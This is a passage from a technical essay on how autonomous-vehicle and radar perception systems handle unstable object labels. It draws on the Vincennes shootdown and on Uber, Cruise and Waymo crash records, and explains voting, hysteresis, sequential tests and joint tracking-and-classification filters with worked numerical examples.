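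This was an error in data association, and the crew had several chances to correct it. The Mode II reply did not appear again, and the ship's main combat system never recorded one for this aircraft. Another operator interrogated the airliner again and got only the civilian code. One officer stood up and told the captain it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship.

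The missing replies should have lowered the crew's confidence that the aircraft was an F-14, but they could not have ruled one out by themselves. Suppose an F-14 answers in Mode II half the time, while a stray Mode II reply appears for an airliner 5 percent of the time (both figures are invented). The one reply then multiplies the odds in favour of an F-14 by ten. Each later interrogation without such a reply multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, so four missing replies outweigh the one received. But this calculation treats each missing reply as independent evidence, and an aircraft with its transponder switched off would never reply. Iranian fighters had flown without any transponder signal during fighting that April.

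The label affected the crew's radio warnings, some of which addressed the aircraft on the military distress frequency as an "Iranian F-14", a description no airliner pilot would have applied to himself. The label also seems to have affected how the crew read later evidence. In the last minute or so, an operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress and a firm belief that the aircraft was an F-14 had led him to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him.

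The officers who conducted and reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the F-14 label was not critical because, without it, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He also thought the reports of a descent were unlikely to have settled the decision. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, wrote that the last of those reports may have been pivotal. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

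Crowe's argument is about the label's direct effect on the captain. If the medical specialists were right, the label also had an indirect effect, because without it the operator might never have reported a descent. Crowe's argument still shows how much depends on the default for an unidentified object. Uber's software treated such an object as stationary, Cruise's post-collision software treated it as a vulnerable person, and the Vincennes crew treated it as an enemy. A system that drops a doubtful label still has to treat the object as something, and that default may be more dangerous than the label.

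A second identification problem on the Vincennes involved the system's track numbers. The ship first reported flight 655 to other ships as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator who selected 4474 got data on another aircraft, which was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asks about 4474 and hears that it is descending at 450 knots, which was true of a US Navy jet but not of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines this mix-up as one possible explanation for the reports of a descent.

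The public version of the 1988 investigation does not record that exchange or link the reused number to the decision to fire. It found that no two aircraft had the same number at the same time on the ships' data link, but somebody could still have looked up the old number after it changed. The ship's report after the shooting gave a speed of 445 knots, which is some circumstantial evidence for this mix-up because it is close to the other aircraft's speed and well above the airliner's 383. But the same report gave an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the investigators matched one crew member's memory of that figure to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The mix-up remains a plausible hypothesis.

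A system that counted label changes would have found almost nothing wrong on the Vincennes, where the aircraft's label changed once, from "unidentified assumed hostile" to "F-14", and stayed there. In San Francisco, the judgement that the taxi had suffered a side collision was equally stable the whole time it dragged the pedestrian. A stable label alone therefore isn't evidence of safety. A safe system also has to detect when new observations fit its current explanation badly and be able to drop that explanation.

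### Two cars and one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup in the same way. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

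According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted the future motion of a vehicle towed in this way. The "persistent angle" mentioned in the filing refers to the truck's position, not a software error. The filing does not establish whether the software misread the pickup's orientation, recognized that it was under tow, or held on to one wrong interpretation, and it lists the cause as "not reported". The official record links the collisions to a wrong prediction but does not trace that prediction to a wrong label, so this is not a confirmed case of undue persistence.

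Random noise would rarely produce the same error in two cars that approached the truck separately, so a shared flaw in the software is a likelier explanation. Waymo listed all 444 vehicles running the older software as having the defect. Checking against another car with the same software would help no more than averaging over extra frames. Waymo had updated every affected vehicle by 12 January 2024.

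A pickup facing backwards while moving forwards can be interpreted in two ways that predict different paths. If the software assumes that the pickup is steering itself and travels roughly where it points, the pickup should soon leave the lane. If the pickup is being towed, it follows the tow truck. A few seconds of observed motion would favour the towing hypothesis, provided that the system included it among the possibilities.

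### What accident records leave out

Most public crash records contain little information about labels. The NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash is unusually detailed, giving a label and a predicted path at each moment. Cruise released Exponent's analysis but blacked out confidential business information, including much of the detail on how the taxi interpreted the scene. The Vincennes recordings preserved the radar data and many of the operators' button presses, but the U.S. Department of Defense could not extract data from the display system that the captain and his adviser used. Investigators had to rely on memory for much of what the two men looked at, and the crew's memories often contradicted the tapes.

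Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* has a similar gap. It covers six events in April 2026 in which the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. According to the filing's chronology, the cars "did not recognize" the signs. That could mean the software never detected a sign, detected but misclassified it, or gave it a label that appeared and disappeared, and each of these failures would need a different remedy.

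The people who compile these records also have an interest in the findings. Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on data that Cruise supplied, Waymo described its own defect, and the US military investigated its own ship. The findings may still be correct, and several are unflattering to the organisations involved. But outsiders cannot check the explanations against the label histories, because nobody has published them.

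A larger problem is selection bias, because investigators examine label histories after something has gone wrong, and nobody publishes the histories of ordinary trips. By Cruise's count, the San Francisco accident was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. There is no public record of how often its software briefly lost a pedestrian during those miles without consequence. Crash reports also don't show how often a system was right to ignore a brief change of label.

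Without those figures, even a complete set of crash reports could not show how dangerous unstable labels are. Suppose labels switched before half of all pedestrian crashes. If they also switch in half of ordinary encounters with pedestrians, switching does not predict crashes. If they switch in only 1 percent of ordinary encounters, a crash is about 99 times as likely in an encounter where the label switches as in one where it doesn't. The crash reports would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires logs from ordinary driving.

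## Smoothing or locking the label

A few public datasets and experiments give some idea of how often labels change on ordinary trips, which crash reports can't show. They also make it possible to judge the simplest remedy, steadying the label before passing it to the prediction and planning stages.

### How often labels change

In 2020 Lyft published 1,118 hours of driving data from Palo Alto, California, including class probabilities for the objects its cars tracked. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, found that the most probable label changed at least once for more than 400,000 of about 20 million objects (2.1 percent). Most switched to or from "unknown", and only 14,500 switched between two known classes. Switches involving "unknown" can still matter, since Uber's software at Tempe treated any object labeled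 "other" as stationary.

Distance does not explain all the switches. The classifier labeled one nearby car in the middle of an intersection as a pedestrian. It also labeled a pedestrian as a car while that person stood right beside the recording vehicle, waiting to cross.

Ivanovic and colleagues tried to remove the switches with a majority vote over five frames, or half a second, but this corrected only 1 to 3 percent of them. Such a vote can correct only wrong labels that last one or two frames, so most of the wrong labels probably lasted longer. If Lyft had smoothed the labels before publishing them, the data would have been missing the shortest switches.

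More recent studies have measured flicker in other settings. Jamwal (2026) examined drone images (*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*). Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined software that divides the space around a car into small cubes, called voxels, and labels each one (*Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation*). *Beyond Benchmarks* gives a flicker rate for traffic signs, and *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* gives one for a test car that drove past a roadside scanner 19 times.

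| Setting | What the measure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drone images | Pixels whose label changes from one sampled frame to the next | 30%, or 26% after correcting for camera motion |
| Voxels around a car, moving objects | Voxels whose label changes between consecutive frames | 42% |
| Voxels around a car, static objects | The same | 8% |
| Traffic signs, after majority voting | Consecutive labels for one sign that differ | 2.2% |
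| Roadside scanner | Frames that give the test car the wrong class | 0.4% |

These rates are not comparable with one another, and some include correct changes. For example, a voxel's label should change when a car drives out of the voxel. The drone frames were samples from longer flights, so the 26 percent does not convert into changes per second. The roadside figure counts frames with the wrong label instead of switches, and those frames occurred as the car entered the scanner's view, while the system was still estimating the car's size.

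A low rate can also be misleading. When Jamwal mapped the drone's labels onto 20-centimetre voxels, 58 percent of the voxels had only one observation and so counted as perfectly stable. Adding small errors to the distance measurements raised the overall stability score from 0.957 to 0.978, because fewer observations then fell into the same voxel. Similarly, if a tracker starts a new track every time the label changes, no track will contain a class switch.

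### Voting, hysteresis and locking

A majority vote stores the last few labels for an object and outputs the most frequent one. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier is wrong in 20 percent of frames, independently each time. A five-frame vote is wrong when at least three of the five labels are wrong, which has a probability of

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.058.

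The vote therefore reduces the error rate from 20 percent to 5.8 percent. But if all five frames are right or wrong together, the vote is still wrong 20 percent of the time. The Lyft result suggests that errors on the road can be much closer to the second case.

Voting also delays the response to a real change, because the new label has to appear in three frames before it wins the vote. At 10 frames a second, that takes 0.3 seconds, and a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 6 metres in that time. If errors are independent, a nine-frame vote would reduce the error rate further, to 2 percent, but the new label would have to appear in five frames, during which the car would travel 10 metres.

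Some defibrillators keep an episode open with hysteresis, which usually relies on two thresholds. A system might start reporting roadworks when its confidence rises above 0.70 and stop only when it falls below 0.45. The label then stays the same while confidence wavers between 0.5 and 0.65, whereas a single threshold at 0.6 would switch the label every time confidence crossed it.

Locking combines a vote with hysteresis. The sign reader in *Beyond Benchmarks* stores the last five labels for each sign, along with the classifier's confidence in each, and works as follows:

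1. Until it has locked a label, it outputs the most frequent of the five.
2. It locks a label when at least three of the five agree and their average confidence is above 0.6.
3. It then outputs the locked label for every frame, whatever the classifier's latest answer.
4. It switches to a new label only if that label appears at least three times in five and its average confidence is more than 0.05 above the locked label's. Answers of "unknown" never displace a locked sign class.

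A system can also lock without an explicit rule because its memory is too long. The roadside scanner infers an object's class from its estimated size. At each update, it multiplies the accumulated evidence about size by a forgetting factor and adds the new measurement. With a factor of 0.92, the estimate could still grow as a vehicle came fully into view. At 0.95 or above, the estimate began to stick. Raising the factor from 0.92 to 0.95 increases the total weight of past and present evidence from 1 / (1 − 0.92) = 12.5 measurements to 20, or from 1.25 to 2 seconds at the scanner's 10 measurements a second.

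### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

A vote uses the same number of frames whether the evidence is clear or not. A sequential test continues only until the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. To choose between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the test starts with a ratio of 1. For each new label, it multiplies the ratio by the probability of that label for a pedestrian, divided by its probability for a cyclist. It decides on "pedestrian" when the ratio reaches A and on "cyclist" when it falls to B, where

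A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α).

α is the acceptable probability of calling a cyclist a pedestrian, and β is the acceptable probability of calling a pedestrian a cyclist. If the observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average.

The classifier from the earlier Bayes' rule example outputs "pedestrian" for 90 percent of pedestrian frames and 30 percent of cyclist frames. Each "pedestrian" label therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and each "cyclist" label divides it by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. If both error rates are 1 percent, the thresholds are A = 99 and B = 1/99. Five "pedestrian" labels in a row are enough to decide (3⁵ = 243), as are three "cyclist" labels (7³ = 343). If the fourth label is "cyclist" and all the others are "pedestrian", the test takes seven labels.

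The two error rates don't have to be equal. If calling a pedestrian a cyclist is the more dangerous mistake, a designer might accept a 10 percent chance of the opposite error to reduce the chance of this one to 0.1 percent. The test would then need three consecutive matching labels to decide on "pedestrian" but four to decide on "cyclist".

Wald's test assumes that the object stays the same. If a cyclist rides for ten seconds and then dismounts, the ratio will have become so small that only a very long run of "pedestrian" labels can reverse it. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the ratio fall below 1. The name comes from the usual version, which adds logarithms instead of multiplying. With this lower limit, five "pedestrian" labels in a row are enough to reach 99, however long the person has been cycling.

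Because CUSUM runs continuously, a threshold of 99 no longer means a 1 percent chance of error. With this classifier and independent errors, a cyclist would trigger a false switch roughly every 40 seconds at 10 frames a second. Raising the threshold to 990 makes false switches about ten times rarer, but detecting a real change then takes at least seven labels instead of five. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels another 4 metres during those two extra frames. That delay is worth accepting if the errors are independent. But if the cyclist's angle to the camera determines every label, the classifier will label 30 percent of cyclists "pedestrian" in every frame, and no threshold will prevent the error.

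### Two recent systems

*Beyond Benchmarks* tested its sign reader on night-time video of dense traffic in India. Without any memory, the reader labeled 64.8 percent of signs correctly. Voting alone raised this only to 65.2 percent, and locking on the first confident label alone lowered it to 62.6 percent. Voting and locking together reached 75.3 percent, and the share of consecutive labels that differed fell from 2.2 percent with voting alone to 0.7 percent. The vote seems to have kept brief errors from being locked, while the lock kept correct labels in place through later bad frames. Locking alone changed labels less often than voting alone but was less accurate, so fewer changes don't necessarily mean better labels.

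The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same dense-traffic scenario. When they added their tracking, locking and filtering rules to a different sign detector, its accuracy fell from 72.9 to 67.0 percent. This result doesn't isolate the effect of locking, because one of the filters relabeled 13 percent of the detector's boxes as "unknown" and the tracker dropped another 7 percent.

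In a 55-minute road test, the system classified signs about five times a second. At the top speed of 71 km/h, the car travelled about 4 metres between classifications, so replacing a wrongly locked label would take around 12 metres of driving, even if every new label were correct and had high enough confidence. At that speed, the system has enough time to lock a label if the sign is in view for two or three seconds. Signs visible for less time, such as those at motorway exits, may disappear before it can do so, as happened in a few high-speed frames.

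The roadworks thresholds of 0.70 and 0.45 come from Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles*. Their system first looks for objects such as cones, signs and workers. If it finds enough of them, a second model compares the whole image with the phrase "active construction site". The system then smooths the combined confidence with a moving average that gives 30 percent of the weight to the newest frame, and applies the two thresholds. The researchers added these parts one at a time. Their results use the F1 score, which combines the share of real work zones that the system found with the share of its detections that were real.

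| Version | F1 score | False detections per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector only | 76.9% | 12.3 |
| With the whole-image check | 85.6% | 7.8 |
| With hysteresis | 89.4% | 5.1 |
| With the moving average | 91.2% | 4.2 |

Steadying the result with hysteresis and averaging removed 3.6 false detections an hour. Adding new evidence with the whole-image check removed another 4.5, more than half of the total reduction. On 490 manually annotated video sequences, the full system found 96.5 percent of the work zones, but almost a third of its detections were false.

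The timing was less precise. The system's advisories started a median of 1.3 seconds and a mean of 2.7 seconds away from the correct moment. These are absolute errors, so they include early starts as well as late ones. The smoothing probably explains little of the error. If the confidence jumped from 0 to 0.9, the moving average would pass the 0.70 threshold after five frames, or a sixth of a second at the video's 30 frames a second. A slower rise would take longer, and the boundaries of a work zone are often ambiguous even to human annotators.

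The same system applies a stricter rule to speed-limit signs. It must track a sign for at least 15 frames and read the same limit in at least 80 percent of them. In 35 minutes of driving it never misread a limit and gave one false detection, but it missed 18 of 39 signs. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues attribute the misses to unstable readings in conditions such as fog and rain at night. The rule is sensitive to bad conditions because the chance of meeting the 80 percent threshold falls quickly as readings become less accurate. If each reading is correct 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least 12 of 15 are correct is 94 percent. If each is correct 70 percent of the time, the chance drops to 30 percent.

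### Is a steadier label a safer one?

Smoothing has strong practical advantages. The sign reader's voting and locking take 0.07 milliseconds per processed frame, while classifying a single sign takes about 22 milliseconds. The rules are also easy to test. With two classes, a five-label window has only 32 possible patterns, so an engineer can check the vote on all of them. The planner still receives one label per object, so nothing downstream has to change.

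A related technique, used in *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026), is to keep reporting an established object at its predicted position when the detector misses it for a few frames. On dashcam video, this raised average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 0.572–0.578 to 0.617. The system limits how many misses in a row it fills in, so it stops reporting an object that has really gone.

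However, smoothing can make the output steadier but less accurate. Yu and colleagues applied a moving average to each voxel's predictions. When the newest frame got only 15 percent of the weight, the consistency score for moving objects rose from 58 to 89, but accuracy, measured by overlap with the true labels, fell from 20.3 to 11.8. Lighter averaging that also corrected for the car's own motion raised consistency only to 62 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 20.1. A small neural network that added evidence from earlier images improved both scores slightly.

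A fairer test of a smoothing rule holds one kind of error fixed and measures the other. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) does this for software that predicts lane changes. It sets the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of cars that stay in their lane trigger a false alarm, then measures how far in advance the software detects real lane changes. Comparing smoothing rules this way would show whether a rule makes fewer false switches only because it reacts later.

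Smoothing also discards information that the planner could use. In the example with 20 percent independent errors, if both classes are equally common beforehand, a label that wins the vote five to nothing is correct 99.9 percent of the time, while one that wins three to two is correct only 80 percent of the time. The planner receives only the winning label, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Smoothing also hides frequent switching, which is a sign that the classifier is uncertain.

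Locking is most dangerous when the classifier is confidently wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a decorative blue roadside board that the classifier labeled a direction sign with 89 percent confidence, above the 60 percent needed to lock. Another class would need an average confidence above 94 percent to displace that label. Since the board belongs to none of the sign classes, the best available label is "unknown", which the rules ignore once a sign class is locked. The system would keep the wrong label for as long as it tracked the board, unless the classifier became even more confident in another wrong one.

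Smoothing therefore works best when errors are short and independent and the car has time for the delay. It can't supply a label that the classifier never produces. At Tempe, a steadier label might have prevented some of the resets, but a vote among "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" could not have produced "pedestrian". If an existing planner needs a single label, the system can still record how close the vote was and slow the car when the margin is small.

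## Keeping an object's history when its label changes

Smoothing makes label changes rarer, but a tracker still has to handle those that remain. Radar engineers faced a similar problem with aircraft whose type they did not yet know. Their solution, joint tracking and classification, treats three things as separate unknowns: which detections come from the same object (its identity), where the object is and how it is moving (its motion), and what kind of object it is (its class). A new label is evidence about the class, but it is not by itself a reason to stop using the object's past positions. Uber's prediction software stopped using them at Tempe when the label changed.

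### A belief over motion and class

Let x stand for an object's position and velocity, c for its class and z for all the observations so far. The joint belief over motion and class is

p(x, c | z) = p(c | z) × p(x | c, z).

The first factor is a list of class probabilities. The second is a set of motion estimates, one for each class, such as how the object would be moving if it were a car or a pedestrian. All the estimates use the same past measurements. If the most probable class changes from car to pedestrian, the pedestrian estimate already includes a velocity because the system has been updating it since the track began.

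Each estimate usually comes from a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts an object's state and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. One cycle has three steps:

1. The system moves each class's estimate forward with that class's motion model.
2. It corrects each estimate with the newly measured position. In one dimension, the new estimate is the prediction plus K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R). P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement, so an uncertain prediction moves further towards the measurement.
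3. It updates the class probabilities with Bayes' rule, using p(position | c) × p(label | c) as the likelihood.

In the third step, p(position | c) measures how close the new position came to that class's prediction, given the uncertainty. The label's probability comes from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier reports each label for each true class. *Multi-target Joint Detection, Tracking and Classification Based on Generalized Bayesian Risk* (Li and Jing, 2018) combines these two terms this way for aircraft. Radar supplies the positions, and a second sensor labels each aircraft by its radio emissions.

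Suppose an object in the next lane is either a person pushing a bicycle across the road at 1.6 m/s or a car pointing along the lane. Half a second later, the person should have moved 0.8 metres sideways and the car not at all. The sensor measures a sideways movement of 0.7 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the classifier labels the object "vehicle". These figures are invented.

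| | Person pushing a bicycle | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Predicted sideways movement | 0.8 m | 0 m |
| Standard deviation of the prediction | 0.40 m | 0.18 m |
| Corrected estimate of the movement | 0.74 m | 0.19 m |
| Likelihood of the measured position | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood of the label "vehicle" | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Probability after | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The label alone would have lowered the probability of a person from 20 to 8 percent, but the position is about five times as likely for a person as for a car, so the probability rises to 30 percent. The two filters also give different positions for the object. The car filter treats most of the 0.7 metres as measurement error, because cars rarely move sideways.

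### Five labels for one object

Class probabilities can also make use of labels that a majority vote would discard. Suppose the classifier reports "vehicle", "other", "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" for one object, a sequence similar to the one at Tempe. Tests of the classifier have produced this confusion matrix (also invented):

| True object | "Vehicle" | "Other" | "Bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
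| Person pushing a bicycle | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Car | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Cyclist | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Most objects on this road are cars, so the system starts with a probability of 0.90 for a car and 0.05 for each of the others. Leaving positions aside, the probability of the whole sequence for a person pushing a bicycle is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.00432.

It is 0.000104 for a car and 0.00028 for a cyclist. Applying Bayes' rule to the starting probabilities gives 0.67 for the person, 0.29 for the car and 0.04 for the cyclist. The belief changes as follows.

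| After the label | Person pushing a bicycle | Car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 5.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Vehicle | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Other | 8.4% | 90.3% | 1.4% |
| Vehicle | 3.0% | 96.8% | 0.2% |
| Other | 13.3% | 86.3% | 0.4% |
| Bicycle | 66.8% | 28.9% | 4.3% |

"Person pushing a bicycle" becomes the most probable explanation, even though the classifier has no such label. A majority vote would have tied between "vehicle" and "other", and using the latest label would have given "bicycle".

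The final "bicycle" has the largest effect, but the alternation between "vehicle" and "other" also matters. Each pair of these labels multiplies the odds of a person against a car by (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.08), or about 1.7. Six such pairs would make the person more probable than the car even if "bicycle" never appeared. The order of the labels makes no difference in this calculation. The mixture matters because a person pushing a bicycle produces it much more often than a car does.

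This works only if the system includes the unusual object among its hypotheses. Without that hypothesis, the same five labels give a probability of 87 percent for a car and 13 percent for a cyclist. Further alternation would raise the probability of a car, because a car explains a mixture of "vehicle" and "other" better than a cyclist does.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If only 0.5 percent of objects on the road were people pushing bicycles, and cars made up the difference, the final probability of a person would be about 16 percent instead of 67 percent. Even 16 percent might justify slowing down. The row for people pushing bicycles is probably the least reliable in the matrix, because test data contain few examples of them. The calculation also assumes that errors in successive frames are independent.

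### Manoeuvres change, but class usually doesn't

Running several motion models in parallel is also the standard way to track an aircraft that may turn or accelerate at any moment. Some older trackers used a steady-motion model until growing prediction errors indicated a manoeuvre, then switched to another model. Pulford (2015) points out in *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* that the new model then had to start from measurements taken before the tracker detected the manoeuvre. A system that changes motion models with every label has a similar problem.

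The interacting multiple model (IMM) filter needs no separate manoeuvre detector. It runs one Kalman filter for each kind of motion, such as straight flight or turning, and keeps a probability for each. An exact solution would need a filter for every possible sequence of motions. With two kinds of motion, that is more than a million filters after 20 steps. The IMM filter needs only two, because it blends their estimates at the start of each step.

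Suppose the probability of straight flight is 0.9, the probability of a turn is 0.1, and either motion continues into the next step with probability 0.95. The probability of a turn at the next step is then

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14.

About a third of this probability (0.045 / 0.14) comes from the possibility that the aircraft was flying straight and has just begun to turn. The turn filter therefore starts from a blend of the straight-flight estimate (32 percent) and its own (68 percent). Each filter then predicts and corrects as usual. If the next measured position is five times as likely under a turn, the probability of a turn rises to 0.45. A second such measurement raises it to 0.81.

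Pulford cites a comparison using a simulated aircraft making a 90-degree turn, in which IMM filters roughly halved the position error during straight flight and reduced it substantially during the turn. An older method needed about ten times as much computation as a three-model IMM filter. The studies in his survey disagree about how carefully an engineer has to choose the transition probabilities. One found that they matter little as long as continuing the same motion is the most likely outcome, while another found that they can strongly affect whether the filter identifies the right manoeuvre.

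Manoeuvres and classes differ in their transition probabilities. Suppose a car disappears behind a bus for one second, or ten steps, when the system is 99.9 percent sure that the car is going straight. With the transition probabilities above, that figure falls to 67 percent by the time the car reappears. This is reasonable, since the driver may have begun to turn. But if the same probabilities applied to class, the system would assign a probability of about one third to the car having become something else.

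Joint filters therefore usually keep the class fixed and let the manoeuvre change within it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-sensor joint target detection, tracking and classification via Bernoulli filter*, write the belief as a product of three factors: the probability of each class, the probability of each manoeuvre given the class, and the distribution of positions and velocities given both. A fighter can turn more sharply than a cargo aircraft, so each class has its own list of manoeuvres. Jiang, Zhan and Xu, in *Joint tracking and classification with constraints and reassignment by radar and ESM*, implement this structure directly by running one IMM filter for each class. They also use each class's known speed limits as evidence, so a class becomes less probable when the object moves faster than that class can travel.

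A fixed class is wrong for a cyclist who gets off and walks. A small transition probability between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" would allow for this, but it would also slowly weaken all the evidence about which one the person is. An alternative is to define a broader class, "person with a bicycle", and treat riding, pushing and standing as its manoeuvres. The person can then change from riding to pushing without changing class, which preserves the evidence that the object is not a car.

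### From radar to sets of trajectories

The approach goes back to Challa and Pulford (2001), in *Joint target tracking and classification using radar and ESM sensors*. ESM (electronic support measures) equipment detects an aircraft's emissions. They compared two ways of connecting class and motion. In the simpler one, the class determines which motion model applies. The fuller one also uses motion to constrain the class, since each aircraft type can fly only within a certain range of speeds and altitudes, called its flight envelope. In a two-dimensional example, combining the two sensors under the simpler method gave better classification than either sensor alone. The fuller method could bring "some benefits" beyond that but was severely difficult to implement.

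Mei, Shan and Wang (2004), in *Comments on "Joint target tracking and classification using radar and ESM sensors"*, objected that the joint filter had no theoretical advantage over an IMM filter. In one sense this must be right, because an engineer can list every combination of class and manoeuvre as a separate IMM model. Three classes with two manoeuvres each make six models. Setting the transition probabilities between classes to zero keeps the class fixed, and the label's likelihood can multiply the position's likelihood as before. The benefit of joint tracking and classification then comes from the assumptions about class and the extra evidence, and an IMM filter can include both.

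Later researchers extended the method to scenes with an unknown number of objects by using random finite sets. These describe a scene as a set in which both the number of members and their states are uncertain. The filter of Li, Wei and colleagues handles the simplest case, a single object that may or may not exist, and adds a probability of existence to the belief. A missed detection then lowers that probability without deleting the track. If the system is 99 percent sure that an object exists and its sensor detects such objects 90 percent of the time, one miss lowers the figure to

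0.99 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.91.

This leaves out the small chance that the object departed between measurements.

In the same filter, the probability of detection can depend on class, so a missed detection is also evidence about what the object is. If the sensor detects 95 percent of cars but only 70 percent of cyclists, a miss multiplies the odds of a cyclist against a car by 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. This update is misleading if a bus is blocking the view, because the miss is then unrelated to the object's class, and the detection probabilities would have to allow for the obstruction.

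Many filters estimate only the present state of each object. *Multi-target Joint Tracking and Classification Using the Trajectory PHD Filter* (Wei, Zhang and Yi, 2021) describes a filter that also keeps past positions, with several class hypotheses for each trajectory. PHD stands for probability hypothesis density, which describes how many objects to expect in each part of the scene. The filter reports the most probable class and its trajectory. The reported class can therefore still change, but the previous class's trajectory remains available in case the evidence changes again. New measurements also improve the estimates of earlier positions.

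The filter's test simulated three planes and three drones over 100 seconds, with an average of 30 false detections per scan. The filter received no labels, so it had to infer each object's class from its motion. The main difference was that planes turned at 4 degrees a second and drones at 15. The filter classified the objects correctly as time went on, although its estimates fluctuated when objects appeared or disappeared. Since both classes could also fly straight, the filter had little evidence for classifying a drone that had not yet turned.

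Revising earlier positions takes more computation, but revising only a few adds little. Updating only the current position took 8.7 seconds per simulation on a laptop. Revising the last five positions took 9.2 seconds, and revising the last 30 took 28.1. Each extra position improved accuracy by less than the one before, and Wei and colleagues chose five.

Li and Jing compared the joint approach with two simpler ones, tracking before classifying and classifying before tracking. In a simulation with three targets, tracking first gave the most classification errors, because each decision relied only on the current motion estimate. Classifying first ignored the possibility that the class was wrong. Their method, which chose the class and the motion estimate together to minimize a combined penalty for errors in both, did best overall, but it classified only slightly better than an earlier joint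 filter.

The weights in that cost could also make the filter lose an object. When Li and Jing cut the weight on miscounting targets from 100 to 10, the filter sometimes treated the accelerating target as undetected, because its class and motion had become harder to estimate and dropping it avoided the penalty for getting them wrong.

These simulations favour the filters because the researchers supplied suitable motion models, detection rates and noise levels. Real systems have to estimate these. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) did this for nuScenes, a public driving dataset. It used the same simple motion model for seven classes but gave each class its own settings for how irregularly it moves and how accurately the sensors measure it. Compared with one set of settings for all classes, this raised a standard tracking score from 73.3 to 73.8 percent and reduced identity switches,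 in which a tracker gives an object a different identity, from 226 to 208. The improvement may be smaller on new data, because *CANMOT* tuned and tested the settings on the same recordings.

The filters were also badly overconfident. Only 5 percent of a filter's errors should exceed its 95 percent limit, but in the best-scoring version 94 percent did. A version that used measured sensor errors instead of tuned ones reduced this to 25 percent and scored 73.5.

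Overconfidence matters more in a joint filter than in an ordinary tracker because the stated uncertainty also determines how strongly a measured position counts for or against each class. In the earlier example, the measured position favoured a person over a car by five to one. If both filters had understated their combined prediction and measurement uncertainty by half, it would have favoured the person by about 1,900 to one. A few such measurements could outweigh many correct labels.

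### Matching across classes

All of this assumes the tracker has attached the new detection to the right track. Many trackers can't do so when the label changes, because they compare a detection only with tracks of the same class. Suppose track 17 is a cyclist, and the next detection appears exactly where the tracker predicted that cyclist would be but is labeled "pedestrian". The tracker finds no pedestrian track nearby and starts a new one with no history. Track 17 continues on predictions alone, so one person briefly has two tracks. If the label doesn't return to "cyclist" within a few detections, the tracker deletes track 17 and only the new track remains.

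This effectively resets the object's state, even though no rule requires the tracker to discard anything. It can also make the belief over classes unreliable. If the tracker assigns each "pedestrian" detection to a new track, the cyclist's track receives only "cyclist" labels, so its class probabilities never reflect the conflict.

Matching within classes reduces computation. *CORT* (2024), a tracker for small onboard computers, divides the matching into one problem per class and solves them in parallel. The work required by the usual matching method, the Hungarian algorithm, grows with roughly the cube of the number of objects, so matching 30 objects together takes about nine times as much work as matching three groups of ten. Matching within classes also prevents some obvious mistakes, such as attaching a pedestrian's detection to the parked car beside them. *CORT* suggests accepting only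 confident detections to limit the effect of unstable labels, but the tracker then misses more real objects.

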